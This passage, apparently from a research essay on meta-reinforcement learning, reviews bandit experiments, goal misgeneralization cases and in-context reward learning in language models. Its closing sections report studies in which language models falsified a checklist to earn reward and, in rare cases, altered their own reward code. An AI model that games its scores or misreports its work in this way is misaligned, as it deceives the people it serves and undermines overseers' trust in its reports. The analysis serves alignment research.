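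The agent's plans predict the long-term effects of its actions. The procedure that forms them strongly resembles a bidirectional search, working forward from the current situation and backward from the goal, with many steps in parallel. The plans appeared during training at the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation before acting. Extra computation can improve a plan found by search, but it would not improve an answer looked up in a stored table.

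So model-free training can produce a network that searches, and although good play doesn't reveal search, as the critic points out, that is no reason to think search is absent. But a Sokoban agent sees the whole puzzle from the start and doesn't need to learn from reward which task it faces, so the result doesn't show that the learning inside an RL² network also works by search. Also, only an intervention that changes what counts as a good plan, rather than just the plan, would pass the test for a represented objective.

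A comparable experiment on an inner learner could use the maze of Duan and colleagues, with several kinds of object as possible targets. Between the first and second episodes of a trial, researchers would alter the activations that seem to mark one object as worth reaching so that they mark another. A network with a represented objective should then go directly to the other object, using what it learned about the maze in the first episode. If it wanders or gets stuck, the researchers may have changed the wrong activations, or the network may have no separate objective to change.

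## What misgeneralization shows about each level

Laskin and colleagues compared algorithm distillation and RL² on bandits with ten arms and 100 pulls per trial. The arms likely to give a reward were odd-numbered in 95% of the training bandits and even-numbered in 95% of the test bandits. Both networks learned to play the training bandits well. The distilled transformer also played the test bandits nearly as well as UCB, the algorithm it had learned to copy, but RL² failed to learn them.

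One might conclude that RL² had acquired odd arms as its goal. But a network can do badly on unfamiliar tasks for at least three reasons:

- *A wrong prior.* The network still learns from reward, but it starts from expectations that fit the training tasks.
- *Failed adaptation.* The procedure by which the network learns within a trial stops working on unfamiliar histories.
- *A different goal.* The network learns and acts competently, but toward something that went together with reward only in training.

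Only a different goal concerns what the network pursues, yet all three can produce the same low score.

### Why RL² absorbs the prior

The outer objective of RL² is an average over training tasks, so how often each task appears affects which network scores best. Suppose for simplicity that the good half of the arms pay one coin 75% of the time and the other half 25%. On the first pull of a training trial, an odd arm then pays 0.725 coins on average and an even arm 0.275. A network that starts with an odd arm earns more than one that picks at random, so the outer loop will favor it.

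Algorithm distillation gives the network no such reason. UCB chooses its next arm from each arm's record of pulls and payouts, and it doesn't know which task it is in. If $h$ is the history so far and $M$ the task, then

$$\sum_M p(M\mid h)\,P_{\text{UCB}}(a\mid h,M)=P_{\text{UCB}}(a\mid h)$$

A transformer that is given the whole trial can predict UCB's next pull without a bias toward odd arms, so it doesn't need the task probabilities. Predicting that UCB will start with odd arms would make it less accurate. Imitation doesn't always make the task probabilities irrelevant. For example, an ideal DPT would make its first pull on an odd arm 95% of the time, because its training labels are the best arms, which depend on the task.

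The architecture does not seem to explain the difference. Laskin and colleagues also ran RL² with a transformer, and it generally did no better than the recurrent version.

### Telling a prior from a preference

Bayes' rule can distinguish an expectation about odd arms from a preference for them. In the simplified bandit, a trial starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the odd arms are the good ones. A miss on an odd arm is three times as likely if the even arms are good, so each miss triples the odds for the even arms. Each payout on an odd arm divides those odds by three. After two misses in a row, the odds are still 19 to 9 for the odd arms. After three, they are 27 to 19 for the even arms, and a Bayes-optimal player switches.

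The number of misses it takes for the network to abandon an odd arm depends on how informative each miss is. If the task distribution had payout rates of 90% and 10%, two misses in a row would be enough, because they would make the odds 81 to 19 against the arm. With rates of 60% and 40%, it would take eight. A network that pursued odd arms for their own sake would keep pulling them after any number of misses.

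A wrong prior also loses little reward in this example. When the even arms are good, the Bayes-optimal player pulls odd arms about seven times on average and loses about 3.5 of the 75 coins it could expect from even arms alone. The payout rates here are invented, but a prior that evidence should override so early in the trial does not easily explain a failure to learn at all. Even-arm bandits also made up one in twenty of RL²'s training tasks, so a network that was Bayes-optimal for its training distribution would have played them well.

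Even if RL² never left the odd arms, that would not prove that it preferred them. A network would also stay on the odd arms if its prior gave the even arms zero probability, or if it had no working response to a run of misses. As with the fake slot machine, distinguishing these explanations requires a second source of information, such as a light that marked a good arm in some of the training trials and that the network learned to use. If the light then marked an even arm, a network that had stayed on the odd arms because it expected them to be good should follow the light, while one that preferred odd arms should ignore it.

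### Training on one bandit, testing on another

Wang and colleagues had earlier run a more systematic set of tests, training networks on each of five kinds of two-armed bandit and testing them on all five. In one kind, the arms' payout rates are independent. In the other four, the two rates add up to 100%. The rates are 10% and 90% in the easy version, 25% and 75% in the medium, and 40% and 60% in the hard. In the uniform version, one arm's rate can be anything from 0 to 100%.

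Training on any of the linked versions hurt performance on independent arms. A wrong prior explains this well, and evidence doesn't always correct a wrong prior. Suppose the left arm pays 60% of the time and the right arm 90%. After pulling the left arm for a while, a player that is ideal for linked arms will infer that the right arm pays 40% of the time, and every further pull of the left arm will make it more confident. If it breaks ties at random, it settles on the left arm for good in about one trial out of six, and then averages 0.3 fewer coins per pull than the right arm would give. Its prior rules out both arms being good, and because it has stopped pulling the right arm, it never finds out that they are.

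An experimenter could still show that such a player has no preference for the left arm. If that arm has paid six times in ten pulls, the experimenter could force ten pulls of the right arm. If the right arm pays nine times, the combined record contains 13 outcomes that favor the right arm and 7 that favor the left, so the player should switch. Researchers therefore need to check whether a network ever received evidence against a behavior before calling that behavior a preference.

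Another result from Wang and colleagues is harder to explain by a prior. Networks trained on the easy or medium version did well on the uniform version, and on the hard version they did about as well as networks trained on it, or slightly better. But networks trained on the hard version did relatively poorly on the other linked bandits. Wang and colleagues suggest that training only on hard tasks may produce a learning algorithm that is more constrained by its prior knowledge, perhaps because the training problem is so difficult.

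But the prior makes no difference to an ideal player here, because the best way to play is the same in all four linked versions. The player needs only a single counter, like the one for the two-step task, in which payouts on the left arm and misses on the right count in favor of the left. A network that had learned this rule from hard bandits would play easy bandits as well as a network trained on them. The fault must therefore be in the procedure the network learned, so this is a case of failed adaptation.

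The difficulty of the hard version is a plausible cause. Over 100 pulls, a player who knows the better arm earns 40 coins more than a random player in the easy version, but only 10 more in the hard one. Each payout in the hard version is also much weaker evidence about which arm is better. The outer loop therefore gets a weak and noisy signal for improving the count, and an imprecise version of the rule loses little reward in training.

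### Methods with and without a guarantee

A meta-learning method is *consistent* if, under certain assumptions, it can adapt to any task at test time. In *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) tested whether this guarantee matters in practice. A method whose inner process is ordinary gradient descent can be consistent, because gradient descent works toward a better score on whatever task it is given. A recurrent network with frozen weights has no such guarantee, because its response to a history unlike those in training depends on how the network happens to generalize.

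Xiong and colleagues found that consistent methods could usually adapt to tasks outside the training distribution, while inconsistent ones could not. Consistent methods still sometimes failed for other reasons, such as poor exploration. Inconsistent methods adapted as well as consistent ones, or better, when the researchers continued to update all parts of the agent on the new tasks.

This remedy brings back the outer loop and, like the retraining Leike proposes, requires a training reward for the new tasks. It also doesn't show why the frozen network failed, because further training could have replaced a prior, repaired a learning procedure or changed a goal. It does show that the architecture could handle the new tasks with different weights.

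### Competence toward something else

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization in terms of behavior. A model is *capable* of a task if it needs only quick tuning, such as a better prompt or a little extra training, to do the task well. Its behavior is *consistent with a goal* if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, a model is capable of the intended task but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

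This definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally, whereas Leike's definition of inner misalignment refers to an implicitly represented reward function. It also assumes that the training score is correct. The problem is that several goals earn the same score in training, while in reward hacking a system exploits a flaw in the score.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why it matters whether a policy has become incompetent or is competently pursuing the wrong goal. If a policy plans with one learned model that predicts the effects of its actions and another that estimates their reward, better predictions would probably make it more competent in new conditions. But if the reward estimates are systematically biased, better predictions could make the outcome worse, because the policy would plan more effectively toward the wrong goal.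 Similarly, a longer memory would help an inner learner whose adaptation had failed, but it would only help one with the wrong goal reach that goal sooner.

The best-known examples of goal misgeneralization come from agents that were not trained to learn within a trial. Langosco and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in three game environments: CoinRun, a maze, and a game with keys and chests. In CoinRun, an agent runs through a level from left to right, avoiding obstacles and enemies, to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the coin was in the middle of a level instead, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same result.

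Making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's average reward, so the agent must have been hitting the coin by accident on its way to the end of the level. An agent trained on levels with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% collected coins anywhere in the level.

A CoinRun agent can see the coin and has nothing to learn from its reward, so this failure involves only the outer objective and the policy it produced. An inner learner with a memory, a reward input and several attempts at the same level could correct the failure by learning that reaching the end is no longer rewarded, but only if training had led it to use the reward input. If the coin had always been at the end during training, that input would have added nothing useful, and the outer loop would have put no pressure on the network to respond to it.

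Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld shows how a behavior can outlast its usefulness. The agent earns a reward for collecting apples and a penalty when a monster catches it. Picking up a shield earns nothing, but a shield destroys the next monster that hits the agent. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters are almost always around, so collecting shields is useful. When the researchers let the agent play for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples.

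It did so only partly, since it still collected more apples than an agent devoted entirely to shields would have. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the time after the last monster, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200 steps. This is the closest available evidence on whether a learned habit of exploring would persist after it stopped being useful. It suggests that persistence depends on whether training includes a period when the habit no longer helps.

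The same ambiguity can arise in the context of a model whose weights never change. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as $j+o-6$. Every example had two unknown variables, and the computer asked the user for their values before answering. The model generalized correctly to expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were no unknowns, it asked pointless questions such as "What's 6?", although the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known.

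The ten examples serve as training data for in-context learning. They fit both "ask for what you need" and "ask at least one question, then answer", so the inner learner's own data, and not only the outer loop's, left the goal ambiguous. A user could try to correct the mistake without changing the weights by adding an example with no unknowns.

### Following a bad guide

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, trained an agent to learn from another player within a trial. The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape with obstacles and several colored spheres. It gets a reward of 1 for each sphere it enters in the correct order and −1 for each sphere it enters out of order. The correct order is a cycle drawn at random for each trial, and the agent can follow it in either direction. With five spheres, a random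 guess at the order has a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

The world often also contains an expert bot that visits the spheres in the correct order. The bot disappears and reappears at random moments. The agent gets no reward for following it, but training includes a separate loss for predicting the bot's position, which encourages the network to keep track of it. The agent learned to follow the bot, remember the route and continue on its own after the bot left. In a test with 1,000 trials, every cycle the agent completed correctly went in the direction the bot had shown.

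Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a very bad order. The agent still navigated well, but it followed the anti-expert and kept accumulating penalties, scoring far lower than a random policy. When the researchers instead flipped its observations upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

Both papers confirm that the agent received its past reward as an input, a design choice that Bhoopchand and colleagues say was inspired by RL² and Wang and colleagues' system. As Shah and colleagues point out, the agent could therefore in principle have realized that it was visiting the wrong spheres. If it couldn't have observed its reward, following the anti-expert would have been the right choice, because the guide had always been reliable and the agent would have had no evidence of a change.

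One possible objection is that the agent lacked the ability to do anything better. It could not solve the task when the bot was absent from the start, so it may never have learned to discover an order by experiment. This was partly a result of its training curriculum. Bhoopchand and colleagues measure how much an agent benefits from the bot by

$$\text{CT}=\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}+\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{half}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

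where $E$ is the bot's score and the three $A$ terms are the agent's scores with the bot present throughout, never, or for the first half only. An agent that doesn't use the bot scores near 0, one that only follows scores about 0.75, and one that also remembers the route perfectly scores 1.

In a small, flat world with four spheres and no curriculum, agents learned first to follow the bot, then to remember the order, and finally to find the order by experiment without the bot. In that last stage the measure dropped back toward 0, though the reward kept rising. The curriculum made tasks harder when the measure was above an upper threshold and easier when it was below a lower one. A version of the curriculum that varied only the size of the world kept the agent from reaching the last stage. The main agent's curriculum varied many more task features and kept the measure at around 0.8.

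The lack of this skill explains why the agent didn't discover the correct order, but not why it kept collecting penalties, which it could have avoided by standing still. Another test by Bhoopchand and colleagues answers the objection more directly. The bot showed the correct route for 900 steps and then switched to an incorrect one. By then the agent had evidence from its own rewards that the correct route was better, and other tests showed that it could repeat such a route from memory if the bot disappeared. It still followed the bot onto the incorrect route.

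In these conditions, the agent does not choose its route by the reward it observes. This is evidence against the idea that a network will pursue reward simply because it receives it as an input. When the guide is always right, or the coin is always at the end, the outer loop does little to train the network to respond to that input.

Two explanations remain. The agent may have following as a goal, or it may always assume that the guide knows the way. In training, penalties came only from the agent's own mistakes, such as cutting through the wrong sphere, and the right response was to return to the guide. An agent that had learned this response would use its reward input and still follow the anti-expert indefinitely. Bhoopchand and colleagues call the behavior unsurprising because the agent had met only near-perfect experts.

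The same behavior could occur if the network ignored its reward input. One neuron that the researchers examined became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, regardless of the reward it received there. This suggests that the network ignored reward, but other neurons might have registered it. One could test this by blanking out the reward input while the agent follows a guide that makes some random movements. The agent had never seen such guides in training, but it coped well with them until about 30% of their movement was random. If blanking the input didn't change the agent's score, the reward input probably played no part in sorting good moves from bad ones.

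Even without the bot, it is not entirely clear what the agent had learned to pursue. Its goal can't have been merely to stay close to the bot, because after half a trial on an incorrect route, it continued along that route alone once the bot had gone. It might have remembered a path through the landscape or the order of the spheres. To tell which, Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest moving the spheres when the bot disappears but keeping their order the same. An agent that remembered a path would then go to the old locations.

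Shah and colleagues describe navigating to the rewarding points as the intended goal and imitation as the misgeneralized goal. That is accurate relative to the reward function. But Bhoopchand and colleagues set out to build an agent that learns from others, and their aims shaped the curriculum as well as the reward function. They chose a curriculum that kept the agent dependent on its guide. In that sense, the agent learned to imitate, as its designers wanted, but did not learn when to stop.

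One proposal is to train with a greater variety of guides, including noisy ones and ones with other objectives, so that the agent learns which guides to trust. With bad guides in the training distribution, the outer loop would favor a network that responds to penalties. If the network learned a prior about guides, it should stop following a bad one after a few penalties, and it should take longer to stop if bad guides were rarer in training.

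### Why an average hides rare conflicts

RL² failed on even-arm bandits even though its training included some, whereas the agent with the guide had never met a bad one. The outer objective helps to explain how a network can do badly on tasks that do occur in training. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the training tasks put two goals in conflict, the expected return is

$$J=(1-\alpha)\,J_{\text{agree}}+\alpha\,J_{\text{conflict}}$$

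A policy that pursues the wrong goal loses reward only in the last term. If success is worth 1 and $\alpha$ is 1%, a policy that succeeds on every ordinary task and fails on every conflict task scores 0.99. Correcting its goal would raise the score by only 0.01, which random variation between batches of training tasks may hide. The policy might also lose more than 0.01 on ordinary tasks while it changes goals.

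The simplified odd-and-even bandit shows how little the outer loop can gain. The table gives approximate average coins in 100 pulls for three players. The last column shows each player's regret on the kind of bandit where it does worse.

| Player | Odd arms good | Even arms good | Average in training | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never leaves the odd arms | 75 | 25 | 72.5 | 50 |
| Bayes-optimal for the training distribution | 74.9 | 71.5 | 74.8 | 3.5 |
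| Learns the same way, but starts with even odds | 74 | 74 | 74 | 1 |

A network that never leaves the odd arms loses only about 2.3 coins per trial in training, or 3% of the total. When the even arms are good, it loses two thirds of the coins. A network could therefore come close to the best possible training score without learning to respond to misses, and RL² may have done this.

Designers can instead make the outer objective depend on the worst case. A *minimax regret* policy is one that minimizes

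$$\max_M\left[V^{\star}_M-V^{\pi}_M\right]$$

where $V^{\star}_M$ is the best possible expected return on task $M$ and $V^{\pi}_M$ is the policy's own. In the table, this objective favors the player that starts with even odds. That player gives up about 0.8 coins on the training average, because it doesn't use the information that odd arms are usually good. Protection against rare tasks therefore has a price, though a small one here.

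*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies the idea to environments of the kind Langosco and colleagues used. In one, the agent must reach a piece of cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earn the same reward on most training levels. Much as in AdA's curriculum, an adversary selects the training levels on which the agent's estimated regret is highest. An agent that heads for the corner regardless of the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary should select more of those levels, which then make up a larger part of the agent's training score.

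In nearly all the experiments, the adversary selected the distinguishing levels more often than random sampling would have. The exception was one method of estimating regret in the game with keys and chests. In every environment, the regret-based methods learned the intended goal at some values of $\alpha$ where random sampling did not. In the cheese maze, all of them did so when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so when the share was even lower.

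However, the adversary can only select levels that the program can generate. The world of the five spheres had no levels with bad guides, so a regret-based curriculum there would have had none to make more frequent. Such a curriculum also needs a good estimate of the best possible return, which is harder to obtain for a whole trial than for a single attempt. Any player would lose some reward in early episodes while exploring to identify the task, and a curriculum that ignored this would count that loss as a failure of the network.

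Shah and colleagues caution that many of their examples were designed to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples don't show how common it is. Knowing that a conflict is possible also isn't enough to predict which goal a network will learn. The bad guide is one of the few cases that researchers found in a system built for another purpose. In the table, "level at fault" means the level where a change would most directly correct the behavior. Several entries are uncertain.

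| Case | What changed at test | Behavior | Level at fault | Test that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL² on the odd-and-even bandit | Good arms mostly even | Fails to learn | Task distribution, or an inner learner with no response to misses | Vary how informative a miss is, and count the misses before the network switches |
| Networks trained on linked arms | Independent arms | Higher regret | Task distribution, which supplied a wrong prior | Force pulls of the neglected arm and see whether the network switches |
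| Networks trained on hard linked arms | Larger gaps between the arms | Relatively poor play | Inner learner's procedure | Compare each pull with the one that the simple count recommends |
| Agent with a bad guide | Guide visits spheres in the wrong order | Follows competently despite penalties | Inner learner's goal, or its assumption about guides | Blank out the reward input, then train with a few bad guides and see whether penalties make the agent leave them |
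| CoinRun agent | Coin moved away from the end | Runs to the end | Goal built into the policy, with no inner learner involved | Make the coin invisible (done: reward hardly changes) |
| Gopher evaluating expressions | No unknown variables | Asks a pointless question | Inference from the examples in its context | Add an example with no unknowns and leave the weights alone |

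## Language models that learn from reward in context

Gopher had to infer what to do from ten examples. In more recent experiments, researchers score a language model's attempt at a task, add the attempt and its score to the prompt, and let the model try again with the same weights. This looks much like a trial in RL², with the prompt as the memory. But most of these models were not trained on such trials, and the researchers usually explain in the prompt what the score means.

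### What sets the weights and what the model sees

A language model's training begins with *pretraining*, in which the outer loop minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_t\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the next token in a text and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. This is an outer objective without any reward, like that of algorithm distillation. Some texts resemble learning histories. In a forum thread, for example, a programmer may post a broken program, read the error message and fix it, and a model that predicts such threads well has to predict the improvement too. Pretraining may therefore teach some of what Laskin and colleagues taught with recorded learners, although nobody selected the texts for this purpose.

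Developers then often use reinforcement learning on scored tasks, such as math problems with known answers. The score is the training reward, and the outer objective is the expected score, usually for a single attempt. A score in the prompt is a reward input. In many experiments, no training program ever uses this score, so there is no training reward to compare it with.

One weakness of the comparison with RL² is that nobody has specified a task distribution for pretraining text. Researchers who train a network on bandit problems choose the task distribution, so they can work out what a Bayes-optimal player would do. For a language model, there is no agreed prior for judging whether it stopped exploring too early.

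A language model can also receive its goal in words. In *What is inner alignment?*, Leike notes that if a large language model is given an optimization problem in plain language and told to reason step by step, it will use a learned optimizer to make progress on the problem. The objective of any such search may therefore come from the user and disappear with the prompt. Leike also treats a prompt with a few worked examples as an inner problem with a few inner episodes, in which the model has to infer the goal. Reinforcement learning on such prompts would be a case of his rewardless meta-RL.

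Finally, a prompt can describe the reward in words as well as show scores. The bandit network had only one source of information about its coins, so it could not recognize the fake slot machine. A language model may read that honest answers score highest and then see an honest answer get a low score. Researchers can use this conflict to test whether the model follows the description or the scores, but its choice may also depend on how it interprets the prompt.

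### Whether the score itself matters

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) tested existing language models without training them further. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. After each attempt, a second copy of GPT-4.1 scored every step from 0 to 3, according to whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. The next prompt contained all earlier attempts, with the word "Reward" before each score.

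The researchers also added instructions, which in one version alternated between asking for an answer completely different from all the earlier ones and asking for one that could "achieve higher rewards". GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the problems at least once this way, compared with 49% when it made independent attempts, even though the researchers used the true answers to pick out successes among those attempts. The scores came from the same model that played the game, so they added no outside information to the context. At most, they let the model use judgments it could already make.

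Song and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Results got worse when they set every reward to zero or kept only the last three attempts in the prompt. When they asked for a different answer each time and showed no scores, the best answer so far was much worse than with the full method. The improvement therefore didn't come only from trying many different answers and keeping the best one.

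The zero-reward test is flawed because zeros are misleading as well as uninformative. They indicate that every approach so far has failed, which might lead a model to abandon a good one. Random scores would be a fairer control, and Song and colleagues used them in a different experiment, on creative writing with the open model Qwen3-32B. They randomly labeled each of five earlier responses with a reward of 1 or 10 and measured the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier piece of text affects the current computation. Of 2,048 heads, 597 weighted the responses differently depending on the label, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of these, 249 gave more weight to high-reward responses and 348 to low-reward ones.

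Since the labels were random, response quality can't explain this pattern. The model processes the numbers, but the experiment measured only attention and didn't test whether the next response improved. Any two different numbers might also have had a similar effect, even with a different word in front of them.

In another test, the score gave the model information it could not have learned in training. GPT-4.1 mini received only the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and had to write their abstracts. The reward was ROUGE recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the model's version. Over 200 attempts, recall rose to 0.59, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44. The model clearly used the scores, but recall doesn't penalize extra words, so the model could also have raised its score by writing longer abstracts with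 more guesses.

Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning emerges in language models while they generate text. They call their evidence a "duck test" because the process has all the outward signs of a reinforcement learning algorithm. But as with Wang and colleagues' bandit network, showing that a model depends on its reward input doesn't show that reward is its goal. The researchers had instructed the model to get higher rewards, and a model that only followed this instruction would have produced all of these results. When they left the instructions out, performance fell short of the best versions.

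### Training a language model over whole trials

Exploration was an early weakness. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris et al., 2024) gave language models bandit problems, with the machines and all previous pulls described in the prompt. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2025) cites it as evidence that language models don't explore robustly without substantial help.

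The alternating instructions in the Game of 24 give the model this kind of help, because the researchers' program decides when it explores. GPT-4.1 did almost as well when it chose for itself whether to explore or exploit, solving 84% of the problems compared with 90% under the alternating instructions. In ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini's best scores averaged 87 out of 100 when it chose for itself and 88 with alternating instructions. These newer models seem able to decide when to explore, at least if someone describes both options to them.

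Jiang and colleagues put the exploration into the outer objective instead. Their method, LaMer, trains a language model on trials of up to three episodes. If an episode fails, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and starts again from the same initial state, with the earlier attempt and the reflection in its context. The trial ends at the first success. The outer objective is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[R_1+\gamma_{\text{traj}}\,R_2+\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{2}\,R_3\right]$$

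where $R_n$ is the discounted return of episode $n$ alone, or zero if the trial ended before that episode. It is the RL² objective with separate discounts for steps and for episodes. If $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is zero, each action gets credit only for reward in its own episode. Jiang and colleagues mostly used 0.6.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, on Minesweeper and on a simulated shopping site. For comparison, they trained the same model on single episodes, with the same algorithm and number of attempts per update. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

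| Task and training | One attempt | Within two | Within three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, single episodes | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban, LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper, single episodes | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper, LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Shopping, single episodes | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Shopping, LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper, LaMer did worse than the single-episode model on the first attempt but much better by the third. Suppose that a success earns a reward of 1 and nothing else earns any. With a discount of $\gamma_{\text{traj}}=0.6$ per episode, LaMer's average discounted reward is $0.441+0.6(0.223)+0.36(0.080)\approx0.60$, and the single-episode model's is about 0.54. If $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ were below about 0.36, the single-episode model would have the higher total. As with the safe arm and the uncertain arm, which model is better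 depends on the span over which reward is counted.

The weaker first attempts could mean that LaMer's model gives up some immediate success for information, or that it had less practice at first attempts, which made up only part of its training. Jiang and colleagues' more direct evidence is that single-episode training made the model repeat the same sequences of moves, whereas LaMer preserved more of the original model's variety. Variety makes it easier to find something new, but the original model had the most variety and solved few tasks.

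The model had to learn to use its past failures. Before this training, it solved 12.1% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts with reflections and 12.9% without them. The outer loop also trained the reflections by crediting them with the reward from the next episode. After training, the model did as well or better when its context contained only its reflections and not the record of its moves. With only reflections, it solved 80.5% of Minesweeper games within three attempts, compared with 74.4% when the record was included.

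These reflections may not accurately explain why the model acts as it does, because the outer loop selected them based on the score that followed. Even so, an inner learner that stores its memory in sentences seems easier to inspect than one with 48 hidden units.

LaMer also gives the model unusually little information about reward. The model sees only a statement that the task was not completed, with no numerical reward. Since a trial continues only after a failure, this statement is the same every time. Any information that could improve the next attempt has to come from elsewhere, such as a Minesweeper square that turned out to hide a mine. In Sokoban nothing is hidden, so a second attempt can help only by letting the model plan again after seeing its mistake. This kind of improvement within a trial doesn't fit the Bayesian description of RL², in which the agent learns which task it faces.

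The trained behavior carried over to some new tasks. Jiang and colleagues left two kinds of task in a text-based household game out of training, cooling an object and placing two objects. The model trained with LaMer solved 81.0% of the cooling tasks and 50.2% of the two-object tasks, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% after single-episode training. LaMer took about twice as long to train because the episodes of a trial have to run one after another.

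### Rewarding progress within one answer

A trial can also take place inside a single answer. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied models that reason at length in writing before answering a math problem. They split the reasoning into episodes wherever words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" marked a new line of thought. Standard training rewards only a correct final answer, so when the model gets the answer right, the outer loop reinforces every episode equally, including the useless ones.

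Their method adds a bonus for progress. To measure it, the training program interrupts the reasoning, makes the model give its best answer immediately, and estimates how often that answer is correct. If $J(c)$ is this success rate after reasoning $c$, then the progress made by the next episode $z_j$ is

$$r_{\text{prg}}(z_j;c)=J(c,z_j)-J(c)$$

The outer objective is the expected reward for the final answer plus the expected sum of these bonuses, weighted by $\alpha$. Suppose the success rate is 0.2 before the reasoning starts and then 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 after each of three episodes. The bonuses are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5. Their sum is 0.7, the final success rate minus the initial one, so they mainly affect which episodes get the credit.

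Qu and colleagues present the bonus as a practical substitute for minimizing regret. They can't compute regret because nobody knows the best possible reasoning for a given budget. The bonus also rewards useful information before the model has acted on it. In Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit, a player who had to commit to one arm at the start would average 1.4 coins. If the player pulled the informative arm first, they would get 5. By this measure, that pull is worth 3.6 coins, although it pays at most 1. A pull of one of the other ten arms is worth 0.4.

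They describe RL² as pure exploitation, because it rewards every episode, and E-RL² as pure exploration, because it rewards only the last. This understates how much RL² can explore, since the same kind of objective trained the network that pulled the informative arm first.

Qu and colleagues also examined a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. When its reasoning ran to more than 40 episodes, further episodes often didn't improve its accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Stopping earlier and taking a majority vote over several quick answers worked better, even though the model could in principle have done the same within its reasoning. An outer objective based only on the final answer had not produced an inner process that improves steadily.

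The bonus produced small gains. On five sets of math problems, it raised the average score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 44.9% to 47.1%, compared with 46.0% for the standard method of training on the final answer alone. Qu and colleagues also report that training with the bonus needed about two-thirds as many tokens as the standard method.

This model receives no score while it reasons. The training program measures success rates, but they never enter the model's context. To get closer to the answer from one episode to the next, the model has to evaluate its own progress, so the setup resembles Leike's rewardless meta-RL much more than RL².

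### Models that came to game their scores

A model that learns from its scores can learn to exploit faults in the scoring rule. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested this on four OpenAI models in *Honesty to Subterfuge*. They told the model in the prompt that it was in reinforcement learning training and that helpful, harmless responses scored highest. In one task, a user asked the model to confirm that a checklist was complete, but some items were unfinished and it was too late to finish them. The reward was 1 if the model made the checklist appear complete and −1 otherwise. After a low score, the model saw its reward, reflected on how to do better, and tried again.

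GPT-4o mini never falsified the checklist in 10,000 single attempts at the harder version of this task. With scores and reflection, it did so in 2% of trials. Repetition alone can't explain the increase, because even if the true rate for single attempts were 3 in 10,000, ten independent attempts would include a falsified checklist in only about 0.3% of trials. The more capable models gamed the task in fewer attempts and more often, in up to 97% of trials. These rates describe models from 2024, but they show that a model's behavior on its first attempt can be a poor guide to its behavior after several low scores.

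McKee-Reid and colleagues chose tasks in which only gaming earns a high reward, so the results don't show how often a model would game a task that it could also do honestly. The repeated attempts also differ from the single attempts in several ways at once, since they come with a score, a record of earlier failures and a request to reflect. In the most serious task, where the models could have altered the code that computed their reward, none of those tested did so through reflection alone.

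The researchers then used the successful attempts to train GPT-4o mini on a series of increasingly serious tasks. In two of three runs, the trained model altered its reward code in a single attempt without reflection, in very rare cases, although its training never included that task. Models trained on data from single attempts never did so. The experiment was small.

### A goal of reward, or a request for it

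The checklist results might seem to settle whether a model pursues reward or the task, which the bandit experiments could not. A network with only a reward input can't choose between the two, but these models chose a false report that scored well over an honest one that scored badly. Under Turner's definition, a model that did this reliably would be a reward optimizer.

But Turner's definition concerns what an agent does, and at least three explanations fit this behavior. The model may have acquired a goal of high reward from its earlier training. It may have no such goal and simply be complying with a prompt that presents a low score as something to improve on. Or it may treat the score as evidence of what the people in charge want, much as a Bayes-optimal bandit player treats a coin as evidence about an arm. In that case, the model would take a score of −1 for an honest report as a sign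 that it had misunderstood the task. Models also gamed a version of the checklist in which a note in the file warned that the user would check for misrepresentation, which weakens this third explanation.

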